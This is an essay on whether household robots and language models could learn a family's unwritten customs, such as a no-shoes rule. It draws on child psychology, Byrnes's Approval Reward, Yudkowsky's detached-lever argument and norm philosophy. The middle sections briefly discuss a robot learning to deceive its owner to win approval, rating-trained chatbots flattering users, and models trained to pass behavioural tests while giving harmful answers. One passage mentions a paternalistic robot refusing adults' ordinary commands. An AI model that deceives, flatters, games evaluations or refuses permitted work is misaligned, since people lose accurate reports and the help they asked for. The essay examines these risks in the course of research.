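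Turing therefore wanted the teacher to have a second channel, language, for giving orders. In his example, the teacher tells the machine to do its homework, and the machine is built to start once it has classed that order as well established. Much of his scheme depends on such compliance with instructions, which is the second degree of adoption.

Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) took up the child machine for a different reason. They argued that a general AI has to cope with environments its designers didn't foresee, and that programming in all the knowledge it would need is close to impossible. They proposed starting it with relatively little knowledge, in surroundings that help it learn. In *Raising good robots*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2017) extended the idea to morality. She proposed that parenting is already a method for teaching morals to alien intelligences, and asked whether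 it would work on robots.

Turing thought a machine could be educated without a body. He conceded that it would have no legs to fill the coal scuttle and that other children would make fun of it at school, but Helen Keller's education had convinced him that two-way communication was enough. Others disagree. Rodney Brooks's group at MIT began building a humanoid called Cog in the 1990s on the theory that human-like thought grows out of bodily experience. The psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser argued in 2005 that babies become intelligent by touching, moving and exploring among people who respond to them, and that designers of AI should learn from this. The argument is quite plausible for customs, because written descriptions rarely include details such as how long a host waits before glancing at a guest's boots, which a robot in the hallway could record every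 week.

### What a family would contribute

The argument for a household upbringing starts from the fact that many customs are local and unwritten. A robot that lives with a family sees people follow these customs and will sometimes break them itself. People react to what it does by correcting it, thanking it or looking uncomfortable. If the robot changes its behaviour in response, and extends the change to similar situations, it will come to keep the family's customs unprompted. The most ambitious version of the argument holds that it will eventually treat them as its own. Sceptics can accept this account up to and including the family's reactions, but they doubt that the robot would respond to them as a child does.

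The psychologist Steven C. Hayes makes the moral claim in the ambitious version of this view. In *Moral Education of AI*, he compares AI developers with parents watching a child leave for college. He argues that morality has to grow and that a rulebook won't be enough, because good choices require a mind that can take another person's perspective, feel the weight of a value and act on it.

Mo Gawdat, a former executive at Google's research company X, popularized the idea in his book *Scary Smart* (2021). In an interview with the NZ Herald, he described a group of robot arms learning to pick things up. He paid them little attention for weeks, until one arm picked up a yellow ball and held it up to the camera. The next day all the arms could do it, and two days later they could pick up anything. Gawdat decided that the machines were children, that they learned extremely fast, and that the people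 they were observing set a terrible example.

Gawdat's remedy is for people to set a better example. In Walker & Dunlop's webcast *Scary Smart*, he argued that people should show machines that they care about ethics, and treat each other as good parents treat their children. He also thinks machines will learn from how people treat them. In Pan Macmillan's *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, he asks what machines would learn if people valued machine lives less than human ones.

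The story about the robot arms gives little support to the view that a household could raise a robot. A program can easily check whether an arm is holding a ball, so it could clearly mark every attempt as a success or failure. Nobody scores a robot's manners that reliably, and no arm in the story copies a person. The story is better evidence that machines can share what they learn overnight, which makes a robot's upbringing unlike a child's. If a manufacturer combines recordings from thousands of homes, each family has only a small influence on the result.

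In *Raising AI*, the AI researcher De Kai urges people to "parent" the algorithms behind their social media feeds by engaging with more varied content. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a critical review, objects that this may change what one user sees but has little or no effect on how the algorithm behaves at scale. On this view, the developers are the parents, because only they can change the system. A household robot would be a mixed case, because the family would control its notes and the company would control its weights.

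### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the comparison with children leaves out the most important part. *Detached Lever Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with a story he had heard about an old science-fiction series. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. They find the lever that makes it dematerialise and install the lever in their own ship, which can then dematerialise too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it used to control.

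Yudkowsky argues that kind and occasionally strict parenting works by acting on the child's evolved brain. People overlook the brain's role because it is hidden and much the same in every child, whereas parenting is visible and differs between families, so they give parenting all the credit when a well-treated child turns out kind.

He supports this with a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat in any weather needs genes for the coat. An animal that grows one only when it is cold needs those genes, and also a way to detect cold and a connection between the two. The flexible response therefore takes more inherited design than the fixed one, although an observer might attribute the coat entirely to the cold. Learning a culture is also a flexible response, and a lizard exposed to human culture would not learn much of it.

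The response can also differ from what the learner is exposed to. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of partial languages develop a creole, a full language with a grammar that the jumble lacked. But Soviet education failed to produce selfless workers because, Yudkowsky argues, there is no childhood environment to which people respond by becoming selfless. A machine exposed to a family's customs could likewise turn them into something the family didn't intend, or not respond at all.

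Yudkowsky concludes that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still have that goal after a loving childhood. He argues that a designer who knew how to make a machine become kind *if* its parents were kind could more easily make it kind regardless. He doesn't rule out machinery in silicon that would respond to parenting, but says someone would have to build it in. He also sees no sense in deliberately building an AI that misbehaves to test its limits, as a toddler does, when it could simply ask. Asking is a sound way to learn a household's customs, because a robot that asks where guests may sit is less likely to embarrass the family.

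### What children do with a custom

Experiments give some idea of how children learn from demonstrations. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees at an African sanctuary, and children aged three and four, how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a stick. The demonstrator also performed useless steps, such as poking the stick into a hole in the top, where it couldn't reach the reward. Some demonstrations used an opaque box, and others used a transparent one that let the learner see that these steps achieved nothing.

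The chimpanzees copied every step when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, they mostly skipped the useless steps and took the reward. The children copied the useless steps in both conditions, a habit psychologists call over-imitation. The chimpanzees were more efficient, but many customs, such as the tea ceremony, consist mostly of steps with no visible purpose. A child who skipped each of these steps until somebody justified it would learn few customs.

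Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil tested in 2007 whether children could stop copying an adult's unnecessary actions. They first trained children aged three to five on familiar objects, praising them for identifying which of an adult's actions were unnecessary, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. An adult then demonstrated unfamiliar puzzle objects, again including useless steps. The children often copied these steps, even when they were under time pressure or had been told directly to leave out anything unnecessary.

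Horner and Whiten suggested that children over-imitate because they may be more susceptible than chimpanzees to cultural conventions. Lyons and colleagues argued that when children watch an adult deliberately handle a strange object, they automatically take every action to be part of how the object works, and that they copy the actions for this reason rather than to fit in. If so, at least some copying of customs comes from a rule for learning about objects, and a machine might do it without any wish to belong. An action model trained by behaviour cloning also copies useless steps, because it is trained to match the demonstrator.

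Copying alone wouldn't make a robot object when someone else breaks a custom. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children as young as two do object. An experimenter taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game, and then a puppet asked to join in and made a mistake. In a control condition, the puppet did the same thing when it wasn't a mistake. Children of both ages protested, criticised or tried to teach the puppet more often when it had broken a rule, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. Since the action was the same in both conditions, the children must have been responding to whether it broke a rule. Expecting others to follow a custom is part of the fourth degree, holding the custom.

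Psychologists disagree about where this ability comes from. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, published in Emotion Researcher, summarises a widely held view that people have psychological machinery dedicated to learning norms, following them and punishing those who don't. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes challenges the claim that people inherit such machinery genetically, and proposes a cultural explanation. If she is right, a robot might not need an inborn norm module to learn norms from people. It would still need enough general learning ability and some motive to use it, so her view weakens Yudkowsky's argument but does not refute it.

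### Pleasure in approval

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has a theory of the motive. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his model of the brain as two interacting systems. One learns from experience, rather like an initially untrained neural network. The other is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards that shape what the first learns.

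Byrnes thinks that one of these inborn rewards explains most of people's interest in norms. In *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he calls it "Approval Reward". People feel pleasure when friends or people they admire seem pleased with them, and displeasure when they seem annoyed. Imagining their reaction triggers a weaker version of the same feeling. Byrnes guesses that people may think about how they look to others ten thousand times a day, often without noticing. Someone who takes his shoes off in an empty house may still feel a little pride because he imagines his mother approving.

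A reader objected that this explains why people follow norms, but not so well why they enforce them. If nobody had ever punished a rule-breaker, nobody would expect to win approval by doing so, and the practice could never start. Byrnes replied that people first get angry at others for ordinary reasons, such as a sister's love of sushi costing them a pizza, and everyone learns that anger at an action is a sign of disliking it. After that, a person can show an admired friend that she values honesty by getting angry at a liar. The reader found this plausible. It is less clear that the theory fits two-year-olds who correct a puppet, since they would have to have learned what their anger signals to others.

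*Intro to brain-like AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2022) applies the same reasoning to upbringing. People have occasionally raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with love and firm boundaries, and the stories often end with someone badly injured. Byrnes argues, simplifying somewhat, that an AI needs both appropriate social instincts and appropriate experience. He thinks childhood matters, since people from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life. He thinks raising the machine in a loving family would probably work if engineers had first installed the instincts, though he doubts it would be necessary.

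Much of this theory is still conjecture. Byrnes believes that small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus determine whether the brain treats someone as a friend or an enemy, but admits that nobody has identified them, as far as he knows. His account of Approval Reward relies largely on everyday observations, which other theories of social behaviour could also explain. The claim that upbringing needs *some* suitable response in the learner doesn't depend on these details.

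### Whether a pretrained model already has the machinery

When Yudkowsky wrote his essay, he could ask whether programmers were going to write the code for a sullen teenager line by line, but nobody writes a language model's responses that way. The model learns from human text how people react to praise, blame, kindness and embarrassment, and if the persona selection model is right, the assistant is a character who reacts in these ways too. It therefore already has at least some of the machinery that a child uses to respond to upbringing. For example, if someone gently tells it that the chair by the window was Grandfather's, it will probably apologise and suggest other seats for the rest of the conversation.

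Byrnes accepts part of this. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025), he writes that language models behave to some extent as though they had Approval Reward, because their training makes them imitate people who have it. Pessimists reply that the resemblance is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side, since he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general AI. His warnings instead concern systems that learn mainly by reinforcement, which would have no approval drive unless their programmers wrote one into the reward.

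A household robot could contain both a language model that responds to a wince much as people do and an action model, trained mainly by rewarding finished chores, that doesn't.

The language model does respond to upbringing, but the response doesn't last. A corrected child is slightly different the next day, while a robot with fixed weights has at most a new note about the chair. A thousand such notes might make it very considerate in that house, but they would be closer to a record of the household's preferences than to a change in character. A company could make the change last by retraining the weights on the family's corrections, but it would risk side effects like those that followed training on unusual tastes in music.

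A model that learns from human writing how people respond to kindness also learns how they respond to insults. Yudkowsky thought it absurd that anyone would deliberately build an AI that responds to low status by plotting against its makers, but a model can learn resentment from its training text without anyone deciding that it should. This supports Gawdat's worry about treating machines badly more than his hope that treating them well will be enough, since post-training may suppress either reaction.

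An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would put identical robots in two households with the same customs. One family would correct its robot patiently, and the other would shout the same information. The researchers would then delete the robots' notes and test both robots on customs that neither family had mentioned. If their weights stayed fixed, the robots should behave alike. If the weights changed at home, a difference would show that the manner of upbringing had an effect beyond the rules it conveyed, though it might not be the effect the families wanted.

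### Rewarding a robot with approval

A company could also try to supply the missing motive directly, by rewarding the robot whenever people approve of what it does, but Byrnes expects this to go wrong. If an owner secretly pressed a reward button each time he noticed his robot following a rule, Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want to be *noticed* following rules rather than to take pride in following them, and would deceive the owner if that worked better. Chatbots trained on people's ratings already tend to flatter, which is a mild form of this problem.

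An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A robot loses one point for the time it takes to change out of its outdoor shoes, and gains five if someone sees and approves. If *p* is the probability that someone sees, following the custom is worth 5*p* − 1 points on average. A robot that plans to maximise its points will follow the custom only when *p* is above one in five, so it will keep its outdoor shoes on in an empty house. If it also gets an inner reward *a* from representing the family's approval, whether or not anyone is there, the value becomes 5*p* + *a* − 1. When *a* is greater than 1, the robot changes its shoes even if *p* is zero. Byrnes's Approval Reward works like *a*, and he says that nobody yet knows how to build it.

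The best reply is that trained systems don't necessarily calculate like this. Reward during training strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and the robot may never learn to distinguish occupied rooms from empty ones. It would then change its shoes everywhere out of habit, as many people do. How long the habit lasted would depend on how much further training rewarded the robot for speed and on how well it could tell when people were watching, so a robot that was worse at noticing people might keep the custom longer.

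In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes isn't sure whether a genuine approval drive would still work when nobody could catch the machine, and he gives arguments for both sides. On the pessimistic side, he pictures himself being caught when he is tempted to lie, but a sufficiently powerful AI might find that picture absurd. On the optimistic side, people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, even though a cartoon character can't catch them. The pessimistic reply is that this sort of pride may still need occasional contact with real people who could find out. A household robot would have plenty of that contact, which makes its situation easier than that of the superhuman systems Byrnes has in mind.

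Even a robot that wants approval might not want it from humans. Another reader pointed out that people don't care what birds think of their lunch, and asked whether an AI would care any more about human opinions. In Byrnes's own account of teenagers, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and may make a show of ignoring the customs of forty-year-olds. A robot with a working approval drive could likewise care less about the family's shoe rule than about what the other robots in the building do.

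## The views that robots would only comply, or would have norms of their own

Many philosophers doubt that a robot could care about a rule about shoes, whether it came from the family or from other robots. They accept that engineers can build a machine that follows the rule, and perhaps one that notices for itself when the rule applies, but they deny that the rule would bind the machine. Other writers think human customs suit robots badly. Field studies of simpler machines suggest that families may do much of the adapting.

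### Why following a rule might not be enough

In 1979 the American philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about language. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, explains his view that some of what people say makes sense only to someone whose sense of self can grow or shrink with events, as it does in guilt, shame or embarrassment. Suppose a visitor takes off his shoes and finds a hole in his sock. He hides one foot behind the other, and the host pretends not to notice and offers him slippers. Engineers could train a robot to offer slippers whenever its camera shows a bare toe. Haugeland would say the robot still didn't understand the offer, because nothing could embarrass it.

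His later work set a stricter standard. In it, he describes commitment as a "resilient and resolute first-person stance" rather than a status that a community confers. In *Commitment*, Crowell starts from this idea and argues that nothing truly binds people unless they can bind themselves. If he is right, a robot would have to commit itself to a family's rule before the rule could bind it. Giving it instructions, or even treating it as one of the family, wouldn't be enough.

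Other sceptics require only that a norm-holder be answerable to other people. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which the players keep score of each other's commitments. A host who tells a visitor that nobody wears shoes indoors takes on a commitment. The visitor can ask why, and can object if the host then walks through in boots. When a robot says the same thing, people assess what it says, but on this account the robot keeps no score of its own and commits itself to nothing, so a visitor with a complaint would go to the family.

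It is also unclear whether anyone can punish a robot. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses the view that a speaker can assert something only if others can sanction the speaker for breaking the norms of assertion. One test case is a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. It seems implausible that the thermometer asserts the temperature, or that pressing the button punishes it. A sceptic would say the same about a household robot with a thumbs-down button in its app.

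The psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard argues that an agent needs a "stake in the world" to handle social conventions, as Hakli and Seibt summarise his view in *Sociality and Normativity for Robots*. By this he means interests that lead it to form relationships and repair them. Bickhard ties such stakes to the way living things are organised, since they must keep themselves going to survive. A bacterium that stops taking in energy falls apart, while a robot with a flat battery stays intact and works again once someone recharges it. Bickhard thinks that current robots aren't genuine social agents, but that engineers might one day build robots with the right organisation.

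The claim that a robot would need interests is more plausible than the claim that it would need a metabolism. A guest who tracks mud onto the carpet sends flowers because he wants to be invited again, and a robot that didn't care whether it was welcome would have no reason to make amends. But engineers could perhaps give a robot the lasting aim of staying welcome, and it is unclear why the robot's existence would have to depend on achieving that aim.

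Brandl and Esken (2017), in *The problem of understanding social norms*, find no evidence that robots understand norms in the way strong social agency requires. Hakli and Seibt, who edited the collection containing the chapter, describe their account as a series of stages. Chimpanzees keep to certain "rules" about the treatment of infants because dominant members of the group enforce them. Three-year-olds who protest when somebody breaks a rule are at a later stage, because they follow the rule because others expect it. Brandl and Esken think that a person fully understands a norm only when they see that it applies to every case of its kind and take the rule itself as their reason for following it. They doubt that robots will reach this level of understanding.

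The final stage is demanding. Many people who follow social norms in Bicchieri's sense, because of what others do and expect, would never reach it either. A robot could fall short of it and still follow the shoe rule for much the same reasons as most guests.

### An argument from how models are trained

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) claims to prove that norms cannot govern language models trained on human feedback. Because the reward in such training is a single number, accuracy, politeness and brevity are all measured on one scale, and a large enough gain in one can offset a loss in another. Sarma argues that an agent governed by norms needs boundaries that it won't trade for anything, and a mechanism that stops it at a boundary without calculating whether stopping is worthwhile. Sarma writes that when an aircraft's instruments contradict each other in a storm, the autopilot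 goes on optimising, but a human pilot breaks off because continuing is impermissible.

The proof assumes that maximising the reward determines everything a trained model does, which is doubtful. A model shaped by rewards needn't calculate them in use, as with the robot that changes its shoes out of habit, and training may have produced weights that work like an alarm. Natural selection also favoured a single quantity, reproductive success, yet it produced humans, whom Sarma treats as the standard example of agents with boundaries.

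Engineers can also add hard limits from outside. A "no go" zone like those planned for NEO would keep a robot out of a room however much dusting it could do there. Sarma distinguishes rules from norms, which also cover situations nobody listed in advance, and would call such a zone a rule.

It may be wrong, though, to require that nothing can outweigh a custom. The robot in the earlier example follows the custom as long as the approval it expects, 5*p* points, plus an inner reward *a* is greater than *c*, the points it loses through the delay. However large *a* is, a large enough *c* would make the robot break the custom, so by Sarma's standard no norm governs it. But most people would run across a pale carpet in wet boots to reach a choking child. A robot that never broke its shoe rule would be dangerous, and few people would think it understood the custom better.

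### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief, a pain or a commitment because of the role it plays, regardless of what it is made of. They can point out that people judge whether a neighbour has a custom by her conduct, without first checking whether she has a stake in the world. If a robot passed the same tests of conduct, a functionalist would see no reason to demand more from it than from her.

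*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines norms in a way that suits this reply, as the product of patterns of sanctioning. On this account, a newcomer who sees a group punish breaches becomes more likely to follow the norm and to enforce it, even if nobody has punished him. The definition doesn't mention embarrassment or self-commitment, so a robot that responded to a family's frowns in this way would count as having norms.

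*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that the most advanced language models already have considerable normative competence, which it defines as the capacity to form judgements and restrain one's actions in the light of many moral norms. According to the paper, these models identify what matters morally in unfamiliar cases, and their judgements vary less with the framing of a question than those of typical human subjects. It also argues that sceptics who claim they can tell when an AI *isn't* acting for a given reason should presumably be able to tell when it is.

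A family's unwritten customs are a harder test for models than moral philosophy, which they have read a great deal of. *Reading the Room* (2026) set up a community of language-model agents that debated questions. To join the debate, agents had to follow norms that the researchers had invented, so that none could know them from pretraining. The baseline agents failed to learn the norms even when learning them would have made their answers more accurate. When community members also had personal quirks, the agents copied the quirks along with the enforced rules, and kept doing so when the researchers penalised it. Children also copy useless steps, but they learn which rules people enforce. A robot with this weakness might copy the father's habit of humming at the door along with the family's rule about shoes.

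The functionalist can treat this as a limitation of present systems. A more lasting problem is that behaviour is weaker evidence about a robot than about a neighbour. When a neighbour behaves as they do, people assume she has similar feelings because she is built like them. A manufacturer that knew about the empty-house test could train its robots to pass it, and some of the retrained models described earlier called themselves well-behaved while giving harmful answers. Researchers would therefore need tests that the robots had not been trained to pass, and ideally evidence from inside the model.

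If a robot passed all of those tests, the sceptic and the functionalist would predict the same behaviour and disagree only about what to call it. In *Robot sociality*, Bickhard (2017) himself raises the possibility that sociality simulated well enough might be genuine, since simulating the running of a program is the same as running it. He answers that a mere simulation might fall short in how it develops over time. For example, a robot might reproduce all of a family's present customs but contribute nothing when the family has to work out a new one after a death or a divorce.

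Some philosophers look for a middle position. Johanna Seibt distinguishes five kinds of simulation, from approximating a process to replicating it, and applies them separately to each part of an interaction. A robot at the door might really take a visitor's coat but only simulate pleasure at seeing him, so the greeting would be social in some respects and to some degree. Alessandro Salice and John Michael suggest that robots may be incapable of full commitments, but that building them to lead people to act as if the commitments were real could still be useful. The family would then find the robot more predictable and engage with it more.

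The remaining difference concerns trust. *Chatting with Bots* distinguishes mere reliance on a machine, which is based on its record, from "quasi-trust", which is based on what people think it ought to do. An owner may be annoyed when her dishwasher leaves the plates dirty. But if she feels let down when her robot shows a guest to Grandfather's chair, she is treating the custom as something the robot owes the family, whatever is going on inside it.

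### Seven troubles with human norms

Much of the engineering literature assumes that robots should follow human norms and focuses on how to make them do so. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, proposed that robots need a "norm capacity" to be people's partners. In their account of the human capacity, people learn norms flexibly, although norms share a general logical format, and represent them in a structured way. A given context activates only some of these norms, and people keep updating them. *Making Place for Social Norms in the Design of Human-Robot Interaction* argues that social robots should behave similarly to humans and that norms are at the core of human interaction.

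Researchers in this field know that following a norm to the letter isn't enough. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz observe that earlier proposals had not dealt with a norm's spirit, which a rigid interpretation often misses. For example, a robot that applied the shoe rule literally would turn away a visitor in clean indoor shoes but admit one whose filthy socks would dirty the carpet.

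Tom Coggins and Steffen Steinert, then at Delft University of Technology, made a more basic objection in 2023. They argued that roboticists tend to treat norms as good behaviour, although people often follow norms that are unfair or that they privately dislike. They listed seven problems a norm-compliant robot would face: norm biases, paternalism, the tyranny of the majority, pluralistic ignorance, paths of least resistance, outdated norms, and norm changes that the technology itself causes.

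Norm bias arises when developers don't notice that a norm is local. Coggins and Steinert imagine a robot receptionist in western Europe that offends some Muslim women by politely asking visitors to uncover their faces. A home robot could make a similar mistake by pressing wine on guests who don't drink. Letting experts choose the norms risks paternalism, as when a robot refuses any command that contains a swear word, even from adults in their own home. If users vote on the norms instead, the majority can impose its preferences on the minority. In a family where three people want silence at breakfast and two want to talk, the robot would enforce silence.

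Learning norms by watching people isn't safe either, because of pluralistic ignorance, in which people may keep up a norm that most of them dislike because each believes the others approve. Coggins and Steinert cite a study of American students who drank heavily for this reason. A family might likewise dress up for Sunday lunch for twenty years because each member thinks the others want to. A robot that learned by observation would record this as a custom and lay out the good clothes every Sunday, which would give everyone further evidence that the others wanted to dress up.

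In other cases, people openly reject a norm but keep following it because that takes less effort. Coggins and Steinert call this a path of least resistance. Their main example is a company committed to equality whose staff still listen less carefully to women who manage them. At home, a couple may agree to share the housework while the woman still does most of the laundry. A robot that asked her every question about the laundry would follow the household's actual practice and make it harder to change.

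Norms can also go out of date within weeks, as handshaking did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. At first, people abandoning a norm look the same as people breaking it. When the teenage son walks through the kitchen in trainers, he may be misbehaving, or the family may be about to give up the shoe rule. A robot would keep enforcing customs the family had abandoned if it updated too slowly, and would drop customs the family still followed if it updated too quickly.

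A human lodger would face most of these difficulties too. The robot differs mainly because a manufacturer can send the same misjudgement to thousands of homes in one update. It may also have an advantage over a lodger, since it could ask each family member in private whether they enjoy dressing up on Sundays. Coggins and Steinert want the research to continue, and they recommend involving users in the design, including people from marginalised groups, and asking them which norms they actually endorse.

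Their argument does count against wanting robots to *hold* customs. A robot that objected to muddy trainers on principle would get in the way of any family that was changing its mind about them, while a robot that merely complied would drop the custom when told to.

### What people expect of a robot

A family might also not want its robot to follow human customs. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) uses the term "mimetic fallacy" for the assumption that the norms for an AI agent are identical to those for a human in the same situation. A person who walks in on a relative getting dressed looks away and apologises. A robot could turn its head too, but this would be little comfort if its cameras had already recorded the scene. The family might prefer a norm with no human counterpart, such as deleting the recording.

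Experiments have found that people sometimes judge robots by different standards. In 2015 Malle, Scheutz and other colleagues reported two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a runaway train in a mine that would kill four people unless a repairman or, in other versions, a repair robot diverted it towards one person. They expected the robot, more than the man, to sacrifice one person to save four. They blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing, and they blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

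A 2016 follow-up that added pictures found this effect for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one. People may therefore hold humanoid robots to standards closer to those they apply to humans, although judgments about an imaginary mining accident are weak evidence of how people would judge a robot's manners at home.

Huao Li and colleagues studied which norms people put first when deciding how a domestic robot should behave in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019). In an online survey, they asked people in China and the United States to choose what the robot should do in a range of scenarios. This avoids the mimetic fallacy because participants judged a robot's conduct directly. Their choices may still differ from how they would react after living with a robot for a month.

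There is little evidence about other cultures. The cognitive neuroscientist Emily Cross and two colleagues reviewed 50 studies of how culture influences interactions between people and robots, and found that most of the research had focused on Japan and the United States. Cross reports in *Culture shock in the robot age* that participants from Asian countries, mainly Japan and South Korea, are often more open than Europeans and North Americans to robots that help with childcare or housework, and often more realistic about what robots can do. She warns that culture is hard to separate from experience, since people in Japan see more robots in public. Countries that researchers tend to group together can also differ. Italians and Britons, for example, had markedly different ideas about how they might use a robot at work.

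Which customs apply to a robot also depends on what people take it to be. Reinecke, Earp and several colleagues point out that different norms govern different relationships, and ask how people's expectations will change as AI takes on social roles. In a no-shoes house, a guest takes off his shoes, a plumber may put covers over his boots, and a son who forgets gets scolded. Nobody applies the rule to a vacuum cleaner. People could see a humanoid in knitted shoes as like any of these, and two members of the same family might disagree about which.

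### Households that adapt to their machines

People have lived with robot vacuums for over twenty years, and researchers have watched customs form around these machines, which have no customs of their own. Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo studied the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum, in people's homes in 2006. They found that its use became social, and concluded that homes and service robots should ideally adapt to each other. In 2007, Forlizzi compared six families who had received either a new Roomba or a new conventional vacuum. The conventional vacuum had little effect, while the Roomba changed how families cleaned and used their other cleaning products.

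Ja-Young Sung and colleagues interviewed 30 Roomba owners in 2007. Many had named the machine or called it he or she, and they adapted their homes to it, for example by moving furniture and clearing the floor before it started. These were keen owners, so the results probably overstate how far an ordinary household would go. It is still plausible that households would change their habits to suit a robot. If children pick up their toys every evening because the vacuum starts at eight, the family has acquired a custom that depends on the robot, although the robot follows no custom itself.

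The physical side of this may not carry over to humanoids. Families clear the floor because a Roomba can't lift a sock or step over a cable, while manufacturers chose the human shape partly so that a robot could work in rooms as they are. But humanoids have limits too. An owner who books a remote operator to help the robot may tidy up beforehand, keep the children out of the kitchen and make sure everyone is dressed. These habits would probably fade as the robots needed less help.

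Social customs could carry over more strongly. If people name their robot vacuums, they are likely to do at least as much for a machine that answers them, and they will need customs for how to treat it. Strasser (2020), in *Social Norms for Artificial Systems*, looks for reasons to have such norms that don't depend on the machine being a moral agent. One is that people's habits with machines may spread to how they treat each other. Coggins and Steinert cite a 2019 survey in which more than half of the users of voice assistants said they were rude to them. Parents who worry about this could insist that their children say "please" to the robot to protect the children's manners, whether or not the robot cares.

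Either kind of adaptation requires people to let the robot into their homes. *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, a 2025 University of Washington paper by Radka, Layne and Cakmak, reports two online studies comparing humanoids with special-purpose machines. The studies had 40 and 36 participants, who lived in the United States and Britain. They looked at AI-generated pictures of robots helping older people with eight tasks.

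In the first study, 45% preferred a set of special-purpose robots overall, 37.5% preferred one humanoid, and the rest were happy with either. Preferences varied a great deal by task:

| Task | Humanoid | Special-purpose robot | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Climbing stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |

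In the second study, about a fifth of participants found humanoids unacceptable overall, and the share ranged from 17% to 56% depending on the task. For help with dressing, participants had more privacy concerns about a humanoid than about a special-purpose machine, although more of them made the humanoid their first choice. One participant wrote that the humanoid's blank face "reminds me heavily of a security camera".

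These answers may be too favourable. The instructions let participants assume that the robots had been extensively tested and approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and several participants said this was one reason they trusted them. All six members of a panel of people with disabilities told the researchers they wouldn't want a humanoid to help them with everyday tasks. Radka and colleagues also note that a picture can't show what it is like to share a room with a moving, six-foot metal robot. The studies didn't ask about customs, but they suggest one way families might limit what a robot learns. If a family let a humanoid do the laundry but didn't want it at the dinner table, it would see little of how they behave at meals.

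People can adapt to a machine without having it in the house. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied whether ChatGPT had changed how people speak. They identified words that the model used more often than people did, including "delve", "meticulous" and "swift", then analysed about 740,000 hours of recordings from some 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. Speakers' use of such words increased abruptly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

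Some of those speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had edited, in which case the recordings would show its writing rather than a change in how people speak. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the recordings include podcasts, and people in conversation seldom read aloud. Other speakers may have picked up the words from colleagues or articles without using a chatbot themselves, which is also how slang spreads.

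This finding probably applies to household humanoids more directly than the vacuum studies do, because the robots would talk and many would run on the same kind of model. But it concerns only vocabulary, and a family can start using a model's words, such as "delve", without changing its customs, such as whether to wear shoes indoors. A robot that greeted every visitor and chatted at breakfast could influence more than word choice, especially among children who were still learning how to greet people. They would pick up the manners of its language model, which learned them from some groups of people much more than from others.

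## Whose customs and whose style language models carry

Rich, educated internet users write far more of the text that companies can collect than other people do, and much of it is in English. A model that reproduces the customs in its training text may therefore bring Dutch or Californian manners into a home in Karachi. Post-training adds the preferences of the people who rate the model's answers, and sometimes habits that no group of people had before. Researchers have mostly studied which people a model resembles by giving it questionnaires that social scientists wrote for humans.

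### Measuring the distance to a country

The World Values Survey asks representative samples of adults in dozens of countries about topics such as religion, family, authority and trust. In a test of "cultural alignment", researchers put the same questions to a model and calculate how far its answers lie from each country's average. Because the questions use different scales, researchers first convert each answer to a number from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest possible rating and dividing by the range. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 3 becomes (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

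Here is the conversion for three questions, with invented answers:

| Question | Model | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would greater respect for authority be good (1), neither (2) or bad (3)? | 2.6 → 0.80 | 2.2 → 0.60 | 1.2 → 0.10 |
| How important is God in your life, from 1 to 10? | 3.7 → 0.30 | 4.6 → 0.40 | 9.1 → 0.90 |
| How proud are you of your nationality, from 1 (very) to 4 (not at all)? | 2.2 → 0.40 | 1.9 → 0.30 | 1.3 → 0.10 |

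The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For country A this is √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.24. For country B it is √(0.7² + 0.6² + 0.3²), or 0.97, so the model is about four times as far from B as from A.

In *Which Humans?*, an early comparison of this kind, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked a GPT model each survey question 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries). Psychologists call the populations the model most resembled WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

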